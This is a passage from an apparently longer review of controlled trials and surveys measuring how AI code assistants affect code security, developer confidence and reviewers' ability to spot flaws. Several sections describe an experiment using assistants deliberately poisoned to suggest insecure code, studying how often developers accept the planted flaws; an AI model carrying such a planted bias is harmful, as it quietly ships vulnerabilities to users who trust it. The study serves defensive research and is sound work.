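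*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of the confidence finding. In it, 44 professional developers, recruited mostly through a freelancing site, were each given two Java tasks, one to do with Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers randomly assigned which task each developer did with Copilot. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one in the Stanford experiment, though newer models have since replaced it too.

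After each task, developers rated their agreement with a nearly identical statement, that they had solved it securely. Converting the percentages into people gives these results, with 22 people in each cell:

| Task | Agreed with Copilot | Agreed without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 14 | 17 |
| Gmail access | 17 | 14 |
| Both tasks | 31 of 44 | 31 of 44 |

Overall, agreement was identical with and without Copilot. Three people with Copilot said outright that their code was not secure, compared with eight without it. This difference is in the same direction as the Stanford result, but Copilot had no statistically significant effect on the ratings.

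None of the programs that Mousavi and colleagues analyzed was fully secure, so confidence was misplaced in both conditions. About 70% of developers were confident even without an assistant, so an assistant couldn't do much to increase false confidence. Developers seem to have failed on these tasks mainly because they didn't know the security requirements. For example, every program for the encrypted connection failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, a step that developers had to add themselves.

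This doesn't refute the earlier finding. The developers were professionals, the tasks were harder to do securely, and the developers knew in advance that the researchers would evaluate security. With 44 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. It does show that using an assistant doesn't always raise confidence.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) also reported mixed results, although it asked developers how well they understood their code, not whether it was secure. The experiment used models that researchers had deliberately altered to suggest insecure code. Developers without a tool reported the highest confidence in their understanding on two of three tasks. People may well feel they understand code less when a model wrote it and still believe it is safe.

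The security result has not held up consistently either. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build part of a web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Among those whose programs worked, 21% of the group without AI left an SQL injection flaw, compared with 7% and 14% of the two Gemini groups. Overall security did not differ significantly between the groups, but the SQL injection result is the opposite of the Stanford one. In the experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, students with an assistant produced severe bugs in C at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. But in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) warns that the result could differ for web programs, where injection flaws are more common.

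## Other controlled trials and why their results differ

Four other trials have compared the security of code that people wrote with and without an assistant. None found that the assistant made code significantly less secure overall. But the trials used different models, tasks and ways of counting flaws, and in one trial every program was insecure, whether or not the programmer had used an assistant.

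### Testing whether assisted code is much worse

Sandoval and colleagues asked computer science students to write a shopping list program in C. The program stored items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. Students had two weeks to complete 11 functions, such as adding an item, swapping two items and saving the list to a file, and could search the web. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without inline completions from code-cushman-001, a model from the same OpenAI Codex family as the one in the Stanford experiment. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 completed code for analysis, 29 in each group.

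C programmers manage memory themselves, so mistakes are easy to make. A student in the assisted group submitted a suggestion that wrote an item's name into a fixed-size piece of memory without checking the name's length. The code passed the basic tests even though it had the same kind of flaw as Copilot's number-conversion code described earlier.

Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the submissions together, without knowing which group each one came from. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and divided the number of severe flaws in each student's code by the number of lines.

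An ordinary statistical test asks whether two groups differ. If it finds no significant difference, the groups may be alike or the study may be too small to tell. Sandoval and colleagues instead used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. The test starts by assuming that the new treatment is worse by more than a chosen margin, and it takes strong evidence to reject that assumption. Here the margin was 10%, so the starting assumption was:

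assisted flaw rate > 1.10 × control flaw rate

Suppose the control group's rate was 10 severe flaws per 100 lines (an invented figure). The data would then have to rule out a true rate above 11 for the assisted group. A small study will usually fail this test even if the assistant is harmless, so passing it is better evidence of harmlessness than finding no difference between the groups.

The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for functions that also passed the tests. The second value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper describes the results for severe flaws as significant. The second comparison is more important because developers are more likely to keep code that works. There, the assisted group's average rate was 22% lower than the control group's, but a rate 10% higher was still just compatible with the data, so individual students must have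 varied a lot.

The result also depends on the margin, and software security has no agreed one. The researchers chose 10% because it is common in medical studies, and they released their data so that others could apply a different margin. The test supports the claim that, on this task, the rate of severe flaws per line probably rose by no more than 10%, if at all. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that these models "do not introduce new security risks".

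### More code at a similar flaw rate

A similar flaw rate doesn't mean a similar number of flaws. The assisted group completed many more functions:

| Functions that compiled | Control group | Assisted group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 139 | 204 | +47% |
| Severe flaws in them | 290 | 451 | +56% |
| Severe flaws per function | 2.09 | 2.21 | +6% |

The same experiment therefore gives three answers. The assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line, slightly more per function, and far more in total. (The per-line figure is an average over students, while the per-function figure pools all the functions, so the two can point in different directions.)

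Most of the increase in severe flaws comes from the additional code. At the control group's rate, the 65 additional functions would contain about 136 severe flaws, and the actual increase was 161. Whether those flaws count as harm from the assistant depends on what would have happened without it. If a project needs all 11 functions, the control students would eventually have to write the missing ones and would add more flaws in doing so. If the assistant leads people to produce software that would not otherwise exist, the flaws in that software are extra.

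### Who wrote the flaws

Sandoval and colleagues also traced each of the 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to its source by matching the final code against the logged suggestions. People introduced 63% of the flaws, and 36% came from suggestions, either unchanged or edited. People also wrote 60% of the code, so suggested and handwritten code were about equally likely to contain a flaw.

The split is less clear than these percentages make it look, because students and the assistant influenced each other. One common mistake was to store the memory address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which becomes a vulnerability if the program later releases that memory. The researchers traced this mistake through the histories of 24 assisted students whose final code contained it. It first appeared in a suggestion in 17 cases. The student wrote it first in the other seven, and in five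 of those the assistant later suggested it too.

Rejecting flawed suggestions didn't always keep the mistake out of the program. One student turned down all five suggestions that contained it and still had it twice in the final program. Another received 69 such suggestions, accepted five, and finished with four instances of it. A person who rejects most flawed suggestions can still accept several if the assistant keeps offering them.

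The researchers also created an "autopilot" condition to imitate someone who accepts anything that compiles. Software requested each function from a model until a version compiled, up to a limit of ten attempts. Three models produced 30 programs this way. Because checking them by hand was slow, the researchers examined only five for security, all from the model the students had used.

| Severe flaws per function | Control group | Assisted group | Autopilot |
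|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that compiled | 2.09 | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| Functions that passed the tests | 2.14 | 2.24 | 2.39 |

Autopilot sets *a* to 1 in the earlier formula. If the students had been good at recognizing and rejecting insecure suggestions, the assisted group should have had a clearly lower flaw rate than autopilot, but the rates were close. This suggests that the students filtered out few of the flaws, although five programs is a small sample and the students wrote most of their own code.

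### Harder tasks

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) suggest in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* that an assistant might be most useful for security when people are struggling. The team, which had earlier compared Copilot with past human mistakes, gave 25 people, mostly graduate students, two problems in C and told them to write secure code. One problem was to write a sign-in function, and the harder one was to carry out a series of transactions listed in a file and then rename the file. Each person had an hour per problem and solved one with Copilot and the other without it.

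Two reviewers checked every program for 11 types of flaw on the easier problem and 12 on the harder one. A program's security score was the percentage of these types it avoided. The analysis included only programs that passed a basic test.

| Problem | Median score with Copilot | Median score without Copilot | Mean with Copilot | Mean without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
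| Transactions (harder) | 54.2 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 |

The paper concludes that Copilot use is associated with more secure code on harder problems, but the difference is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The published totals imply that, on the harder problem, the ten working programs written with Copilot had an average of 5.2 types of flaw each and the eight written without it had 6.0. On the easier problem, the average was slightly worse with Copilot. Of the seventeen people who produced working programs for both problems, eight did better with Copilot and nine did better without it.

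Asare and colleagues think that people facing a hard problem look for any solution instead of a secure one, whereas Copilot's suggestions don't get worse under time pressure. The study didn't test this explanation, but participants edited a slightly smaller share of accepted suggestions on the harder problem, 17% compared with 22%. They accepted 84% of all suggestions, far more than the 20% to 35% common in company logs of inline completions. Nineteen of the 25 participants were using Copilot for the first time.

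On hard tasks, the benefit of an assistant is much clearer for correctness than for security. In the Java trial by Mousavi and colleagues, everyone completed the easier task, the encrypted connection. On the Gmail task, 10 of 22 programs worked without Copilot (45%) and 20 of 22 worked with it (91%). The average time fell from 62 minutes to 23 with Copilot. None of the programs the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot, so on this task Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs.

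This result also shows a problem with comparing only working programs, as several of the trials do. The problem is similar to that of comparing only insecure answers in the Stanford experiment. More experienced developers were more likely to complete the Gmail task, so those who completed it without Copilot were probably more skilled than those who completed it with Copilot. Comparing the two groups could therefore hide some security benefit of using the assistant. The problem made little difference in this trial because almost every program had the same flaws.

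### Flaws that became less common, and flaws that didn't

In the largest trial, Jost and colleagues assigned 53 developers to each of three groups (no AI, free Gemini and paid Gemini). The developers had to write a Python web application with accounts, a login and a personal list of links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and gave each program one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

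Among the 138 working programs, the average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. No pair of groups differed significantly. The largest difference, between no AI and paid Gemini, had a p-value of 0.065 after correcting for three comparisons, so a modest improvement remains possible.

The overall score hides large differences between types of flaw:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
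|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Secure password storage means keeping each password in a scrambled form that makes guessing it very slow, so that someone who steals the database can't easily read the passwords. Password storage flaws were about half as common with Gemini. The paper does not appear to test this difference separately, but a standard test on the counts, with the two Gemini groups combined, gives a p-value of about 0.006. This is below 0.01, the stricter threshold for testing five types of flaw.

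Vulnerability to cross-site request forgery was almost universal in all three groups. In this attack, a page on another website makes a visitor's browser send a request to an application where the visitor is logged in, for example to delete a saved link. To prevent this, the application has to check that the request came from one of its own pages, usually by including a secret value in each form. The forms work normally without that check. Only four participants reported taking measures against the attack, while 19 reported protecting their code against SQL injection. None mentioned having trouble with cross-site request forgery, so most participants probably never considered it.

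The trial by Mousavi and colleagues shows a similar pattern. On the connection task, 19 of 22 programs without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or did not specify a version. All 44 programs left out the hostname check, which compares the name on the server's certificate with the server's own name. An attacker who can intercept the connection could therefore present a valid certificate for a different server and receive the program's data.

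On the Gmail task, five types of flaw appeared both with and without Copilot, including missing protections against forged or intercepted authorization requests. A sixth, sending data without encryption, appeared in only two programs, both written without Copilot.

### Asking for a security review afterwards

Mousavi and colleagues told participants that their code would be evaluated for security, but only seven mentioned security in a prompt to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review of a working Gmail program, received several recommendations, and finished without fixing the flaws. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code Copilot first wrote accepted any certificate, which would let anyone impersonate the server. Copilot corrected that flaw after the participant asked it to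 check the code again for security.

To test how much such a request could achieve, the researchers added a prompt to the 38 chat sessions still available, asking Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". On the connection task, Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol, and the one case where a program trusted every certificate. It fixed only 42% of the missing hostname checks. In just under half of the cases it didn't fix, it recommended the check without adding it.

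The prompt was much less useful on the Gmail task. Copilot's answers included advice to store passwords and access keys more safely, but didn't mention three of the other missing protections. A developer could have asked for a review, followed every recommendation, and still had an insecure program.

The researchers added the prompts after the sessions had ended, so this follow-up shows what the model could have fixed but not what developers would have done with the answer. The one participant who asked for a review ignored the advice, but one person is too few to predict how others would respond.

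### Experience and confidence

In the trial by Jost and colleagues, more experienced programmers tended to score higher on security, but the paper gives two different sizes for the effect. The text first reports that each additional standard deviation of experience, roughly five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43, while the results table and a later sentence give 1.23. Both figures are statistically significant, so the direction is not in doubt, but neither is safe to cite without checking the underlying data.

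Security experience didn't have the same association. Developers who reported some scored 1.95 on average, compared with 2.20 for those who reported none, but the difference was not significant. The category included anyone who had taken a course or worked on security in their spare time, so it may be a poor measure of whether a person knew how to prevent these five flaws.

All three groups were fairly confident in the security of their programs, rating it 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini on a scale from 1 to 7. But their programs avoided only about two of the five flaws. Confidence was similarly misplaced in the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, with or without Copilot. The study by Asare and colleagues comes closer to the Stanford result. On the harder problem, people without Copilot were generally less confident in their code's security than people with it.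 Their code was also slightly less secure, so their lower confidence was partly justified.

### Agents and other ways of presenting code

None of these trials tested a coding agent. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (Aribe and Labastida, 2026) later tested something closer to vibe coding. In that experiment, 15 professional developers and 15 advanced students each wrote one program by hand, one with an AI-assisted tool, and one by describing what they wanted to a chatbot. Vibe coding was 27% faster than writing by hand, but the resulting code had more vulnerabilities.

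This is the only later trial to report that AI made code less secure overall, but it is weak evidence. The researchers deliberately selected participants to represent industry and education, and they describe the design as quasi-experimental. The paper is inconsistent about whether the conversational tool was Copilot or ChatGPT. The trial also relied on two scanners to find vulnerabilities, including CodeQL, which found none of the known flaws in Asare and colleagues' sample programs. Sandoval and colleagues had also rejected CodeQL because it produced too many false positives and false negatives.

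The experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, measured speed, not security, though its developers used an editor with a coding agent, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied security by watching 14 professionals work with Gemini's command-line agent, but they had no control group. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned developers to work with or without a coding agent and then compared the security of their code. This is a serious gap because agents now write a large share of new code.

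There is better evidence that the design of a completion tool matters. In *HiLDe*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that highlights the points where the model could have written importantly different code. When it suggests code to store a password, for example, it may highlight the name of the scrambling method. Clicking the name shows the model's alternatives, with a short explanation of how secure each one is.

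Eighteen people, mostly students, used both this assistant and an ordinary one on security-related tasks in Python and C. They produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with the highlighting, even though most had little security training. This shows that an assistant's effect depends on how it presents its suggestions as well as on the model. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, and there was no condition without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether highlighting makes assisted code safer than handwritten code.

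### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Model | Participants | Task | Security measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | codex-davinci-002 | 47, mostly students | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Secure answers on each task | Less secure, most clearly for encryption |
| Sandoval and colleagues | code-cushman-001 | 58 students | Linked list in C | Severe flaws per line | Probably no more than 10% worse |
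| Asare and colleagues | Copilot, based on Codex | 25, mostly graduate students | Two programs in C | Share of possible flaws avoided | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | Gemini, free and paid | 159, mostly freelancers | Web application in Python | Score out of five | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o | 44 professionals | Two programs in Java | Types of flaw in each program | No program fully secure in either condition |
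| Aribe and Labastida | Copilot and ChatGPT | 30 professionals and students | Three small applications | Scanner findings | More vulnerabilities |

Most of these trials were small, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. The clearest conflict is between the Stanford experiment and the Gemini trial, over SQL injection.

A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that if the true effect were the same in both trials, a gap this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time. That calculation uses the 7% given for the control group in the Stanford paper's text. With the 21% in its results table, the probability rises to about 10%, so the two trials may not disagree. Asare and colleagues found almost no difference on their harder problem, where nine of ten programs written with Copilot and seven of eight written without it were open to SQL injection.

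Newer models may also explain some of the differences. The two Gemini groups used models about two years newer than the Stanford participants' and did better on SQL injection. However, the Stanford experiment and the one by Sandoval and colleagues used models from the same family and period and reached different conclusions, so something besides the model must matter. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, helped developers complete a hard task without making their code significantly more secure. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap between working and secure code in agents tested without people. Current models are stronger than all of these, so results with them could differ.

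The form of the suggestions also differed. Stanford participants could copy whole functions, whereas the students writing C saw short completions and built each function piece by piece. People may think more about a function they assemble in small steps, but no trial has compared the two methods using the same model and tasks.

The type of flaw explains the detailed results better than any of these. Assistants seem to help when the secure solution is well known and replaces the insecure one, as with password storage. They help less when security requires an extra step that nobody asked for, such as a hostname check or protection against forged requests. Models are trained on many programs that leave these steps out, and developers who don't know about them have no reason to ask for them. This would explain why overall scores barely change even when particular flaws become much less common.

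A weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to call a flaw obscure after seeing that people missed it. SQL injection is among the best-known flaws, yet it appeared in nearly every program written for Asare and colleagues' harder problem. The programming language may be part of the reason, since that problem was in C and the Gemini trial used Python. A fairer test would have experts rate how well known each flaw is before the trial.

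What participants were told about security doesn't explain why the trials' results differ. Participants in the Stanford trial knew that the problems involved security, and those in three of the later trials were told to write secure code or that they would be judged on it. These four trials produced both the least and the most favorable results for an assistant. Sandoval and colleagues told students that their study tested how the assistant affects code writing, and their result falls between those two.

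An instruction to developers may have little effect if they don't pass it on to the assistant, and most developers in the Java trial did not. Bappy and colleagues observed 14 professionals who had just been interviewed about security, and none mentioned it in their first prompt to the agent.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested security instructions given directly to coding agents. Two agents each built 100 web applications twice, once with a fixed block of security requirements and once without. The paper attributes the exposure it found to the agents' choice of libraries, not to the security requirements. No developers took part, so the experiment can't show whether developers given the same instruction would pass it on to the tool or check the code more carefully. To separate the effects of the assistant and the instruction, a trial would have to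 randomize both.

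## Whether developers notice insecure code when they look at it

A developer can let a flaw through by not reading the code, or by reading it and missing the flaw. Requiring more review only helps with the first problem. A reader also has to know what to look for and be thinking about security to notice a flaw like the one in the order-history query.

In the earlier formula, d is the share of accepted flaws that later checks catch. When the only later check is a person reading the code, d depends on two things:

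d = r × s

The share of flaws that developers catch depends on how many of the flawed changes they read and how many of the flaws they notice in those changes. If they read 70% of flawed changes and notice 30% of the flaws in them, they catch 21% of all flaws. Making them read every change would raise that only to 30%. Researchers can roughly estimate how many changes get read from pull-request records, but to estimate how many flaws readers notice, they need code in which they already know where the flaws are.

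### Professionals with an assistant that suggests insecure code

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, by Oh and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether developers notice insecure suggestions. The researchers divided thirty professional developers from three companies into three groups of ten. One group used a tool that generated code from a description, one used a completion tool that suggested the next part of a line, and one had no assistant. The researchers had set both tools to suggest insecure code, but didn't tell participants this or that the study was about security.

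The first task was to encrypt social security numbers. The suggested code wrote the secret key into the program and used ECB, a mode that encrypts identical blocks of text identically. The second task was to fetch student records from a database, and the suggested code built the query by joining strings. The third was to look up a website's numerical address by running a system command, and the suggested code let an attacker add their own commands.

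The table shows how many programs had each flaw, with the share that came from the planted suggestion in brackets:

| Flaw | Generator | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Generator users kept the planted flaw in 33 of 40 possible cases (83%). This is a rare direct estimate of *a*, the share of insecure suggestions that developers accept, and it is far above the overall acceptance rates in most usage logs.

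In four of the other seven cases, developers avoided the flaw for reasons other than noticing it. One person wrote their own code in three of these cases because they weren't sure the tool's code would work. Another avoided the tool on the address task so that she would think of her own solution first. In the remaining three cases, developers changed the suggestion to make it safer, but one of these changes is doubtful. The researchers counted the program as secure, although the filter the developer added rejects two special characters but not the semicolon, which can also separate commands.

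The same developer realized that the encryption key should be random and tried to generate one, but used the planted key after hitting errors and running short of time. Developers who notice a flaw may therefore still leave it in the code.

According to Oh and colleagues, most users of the code generator skimmed the suggested code, focusing on its logic, and submitted it once the output looked right. Four weren't confident they understood their code.

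The group without a tool wrote safer code on two of the three tasks, but this seems to have had more to do with where the first draft came from than with how well anyone checked it. On the encryption task, several people had found web pages with a secure example. On the address lookup task, eight people kept the command's default setting, which is safe. On the database task, nine out of ten wrote a query that was open to injection, and the tenth said their code had become secure by accident while they were removing errors.

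Similarly, the completion tool's numbers were lower because its users usually started with a web search and pasted in what they found, so the tool often had no chance to make its suggestion. One user had already chosen a secure encryption mode, then hit an unrelated error and accepted the insecure mode while trying to fix it.

Four people in each group worked mainly in cybersecurity. Counting all four flaws for everyone who had a tool, the security experts' programs contained 25 of a possible 32 flaws (78%) and the others' contained 33 of 48 (69%). Most of the experts already knew about the problems when the researchers asked afterwards. They said that they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. (The comparison is less sharp than it sounds, because the other developers mostly built program-analysis tools, which are indirectly related to security.)

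Groups of ten are very small. For the encryption mode, 8 of 10 programs written with the generator were weak, compared with 1 of 9 written with no tool, which is a convincing difference (p = 0.005 by Fisher's exact test). For command injection, the difference between 7 of 10 and 2 of 10 could still be chance (p = 0.07). The paper reports a much smaller p-value for all the tasks together, but that figure matches a test that treats the 118 results as if each came from a different person.

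The researchers planted the flaws, so the experiment shows what happens once an insecure suggestion appears, not how often an ordinary assistant would lead a professional into these mistakes. The participants were also paid $12 to write code that nobody would use, and they might take more care over their employer's product.

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) later tested whether warnings help. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, they gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, an assistant suggested MD5, the broken method mentioned earlier. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines all raised awareness, but 32% of the developers warned about insecure AI suggestions still accepted a weak one, mistakenly believing it was secure.

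### Finding flaws in code that people wrote

Reviewers also miss vulnerabilities when no AI is involved. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing staff vacations. The instructions did not mention security. Some received a version with a SQL query built by joining strings, and the others received one that failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit.

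On the first reading, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection flaw, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw. The researchers then revealed that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL flaw and 7 found the negative-number flaw. That left 19% who had missed the SQL flaw and 68% who had missed the negative-number flaw.

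Most participants who found the SQL flaw on the second reading said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Those who never found it most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. About half of all participants found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, so many had clearly been paying attention. Eight people who missed the negative-number flaw mistook this bug for the vulnerability.

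Two-thirds of these reviewers noticed a joined query, but nine out of ten developers who used the generator in the study by Oh and colleagues accepted one. The samples differ, and people who volunteer for a code-review study may be unusually good at reviewing code. The two groups also had different aims, since a reviewer looks for faults while someone finishing a task looks for code that works. A developer deciding whether to accept a suggestion is supposed to look for both.

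In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) then tested whether better instructions help. They randomly assigned 150 people to review 160 lines of Java for registering users. The code protected passwords with MD5 and wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file whenever a database error occurred.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
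|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper's own table gives 61% for the last figure, but its counts are 28 out of 41.)

Asking reviewers to look for security problems roughly tripled the share who found the use of MD5. Braz and colleagues describe detection as "eight times" more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Giving reviewers a checklist as well brought no measurable further improvement, even when the researchers had written a short one for this change and its two flaws. More than half of the reviewers given the short checklist still missed the password in the log.

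Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password, but there was no clear link between time spent and finding the MD5 problem. This makes sense, because a patient reader can work out from the code that a password is ending up in a log, but not that MD5 is broken. One participant who missed the MD5 problem thought MD5 was a good choice.

Reviewers in ordinary projects may not think about security much. The 2021 paper by Braz and colleagues cites a study of Chromium, the open-source browser project, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. The share is presumably low in part because most changes have no such flaws.

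### Reviewing code labeled as AI-written

Reviewers might catch more problems in AI-written code if they are more suspicious of it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some sections carried a label saying that an AI tool had generated them. Each section appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so the effect of the label could be separated from the effect of the code itself.

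Reviewers spent longer looking at AI-labeled code. On a 25-line section they spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, while on very short sections the label made little difference. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between fixations, a measure used because short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading. Many reviewers said they had read the AI-labeled code more thoroughly, but the measurements show only that they spent more time on it.

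The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone found them. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs, and another in which reviewers who believed a machine had written the code shifted their attention from the code to its tests. That shift would work poorly against a flaw like the joined query, which passes ordinary tests.

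In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but described checking both in largely similar ways.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) examined how the claimed author of a repair affects reviewers' choices. The final sample was 79 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real vulnerabilities, participants chose between two repairs, both written by AI models. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the repairs and let them choose again. The results suggested that participants tended to switch to the supposedly human repair, but most explanations did not mention authorship.

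Both repairs in each pair had passed security tests and a manual check, so neither choice was a mistake and the experiment can't measure whether reviewers notice insecure code. The odds that reviewers chose a repair rose by a factor of about 2.6 for each extra point (out of five) on preserving the program's existing behavior, and by about 2.1 for each extra point on removing the vulnerability. Although the task was entirely about fixing a security flaw, reviewers cared at least as much about keeping the program working as about removing the flaw.

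Some participants in the study did not seem to read the code. Iannone and colleagues asked eight simple questions about what the repairs contained, such as the name of a new method. They discarded 26 of 119 usable responses because the participant got at least five wrong, so the published results cover only people who had looked at the code. All 26 came from students, who could earn bonus points for taking part, so they are a poor guide to how professionals behave.

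These experiments compare labels or preferences, and none reports how many vulnerabilities people find when they review code that an AI tool actually wrote.

### Whether training helps

Security courses seem to help people spot insecure code less than one might hope. Before their experiment, Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, 69% of whom had taken an undergraduate security course. The survey included two short pieces of code, each with a vulnerability, and asked which lines were at fault. Of the respondents, 41% found a mistake in handling secret keys, 18.5% found one in encryption, and only 8.4% found both. They knew there was something to find, so the low scores mostly reflect difficulty recognizing vulnerabilities rather than a failure to look for them. Self-reported security background was only weakly correlated with the score (0.18).

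In the 2021 review experiment, people who had taken security courses or training were more likely to find the SQL flaw. But training no longer had a significant effect in the full analysis, which covered both flaws and adjusted for other differences. The habits that still mattered were reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code.

The evidence on general experience is mixed. Oh and colleagues found no significant relationship between years of programming and resisting the planted suggestions, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code in the Gemini trial by Jost and colleagues. None of these studies randomly assigned people to training, so they can't show what a good course would achieve.

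### How many flaws a reader could catch

The two experiments on human-written code give the best available estimates of s:

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt to consider security |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Missing check for negative numbers | 21% | 32% |
| MD5 for passwords | 21% | 61% |
| Password written to a log | 3% | 46% |

(The prompted figures in the first two rows include people who found the flaw on the first reading. In the last two rows, a separate group received the prompt from the start.)

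Multiplying these rates by r gives d. At the company described earlier that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with some human review had fallen from 89% to 68% by April 2026. On the generous assumption that each reviewer read the whole change, d for a flaw that 21% of readers notice would have fallen from 0.19 to 0.14. Reviewing every change would raise it only to 0.21. If the company kept reviewing 68% of changes but its reviewers looked for security problems as effectively as the prompted participants did for MD5, d would be about 0.41.

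For someone reading code without focusing on security, d is therefore plausibly between almost zero and 0.65, depending on the flaw. About 0.2 seems a reasonable guess for flaws less well known than SQL injection. If the reader is prompted to consider security, d might be 0.3 to 0.8. These ranges are rough because they come from four flaws in short Java programs.

Developers could do worse or better in real reviews than in this study. Participants knew that researchers would study their reviews, and every change contained a vulnerability. At work, most changes probably don't, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rarely appears. An instruction to look for security problems may also lose its effect when it comes with every pull request. But reviewers at work usually know the project and have more reason to care about it.

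A second reader would help. If two people each had a 21% chance of noticing a flaw, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would notice it 38% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because developers can share the same gaps in knowledge. For example, if neither knows that MD5 is broken, neither will notice that using it is a flaw.

In the invented example at the start, later checks catch half of the 30 accepted flaws, so 15 ship. If the only check were a person who read every change and caught 20% of the flaws (d = 0.2), 24 would ship.

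## What developers say about checking AI-written code

Experiments can measure how many flaws people notice when they read code, but not how often they read it at work or why they skip it. Evidence on those points comes from what developers say in surveys and interviews. Companies that sell tools for testing, reviewing or controlling code paid for most of the large surveys. They benefit from a finding that developers check too little, so the exact wording of the survey questions matters as much as the headline percentages.

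### How many developers always check

Sonar sells SonarQube, a static analysis tool. For Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 1,149 people answered an online questionnaire in October 2025. Most were software engineers, and all had used AI at work in the past year. They rated their agreement with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". (Committing records a change in the project's history.)

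| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 3% |

Sonar counts only the first row and concludes that 48% of developers always check. Those who "somewhat" agreed that they "always" check may mean that they check most of the time, or that they check everything quickly. Only 14% disagreed with the statement, so ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* is wrong to say in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check AI code.

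Sonar's best-known figure, that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to be functionally correct, uses the same strict rule. Only 4% completely agreed that they trust it, and the other 96% includes people who somewhat agreed. A differently worded question can give nearly the opposite impression. Qodo, which sells an AI code reviewer, commissioned a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders in March 2026. Its *AI coding paradox report* describes confidence in AI output as high, and CoderLegion's *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True* puts the share of confident developers at 94%. The two results are compatible, since people can be confident in a tool without trusting it fully.

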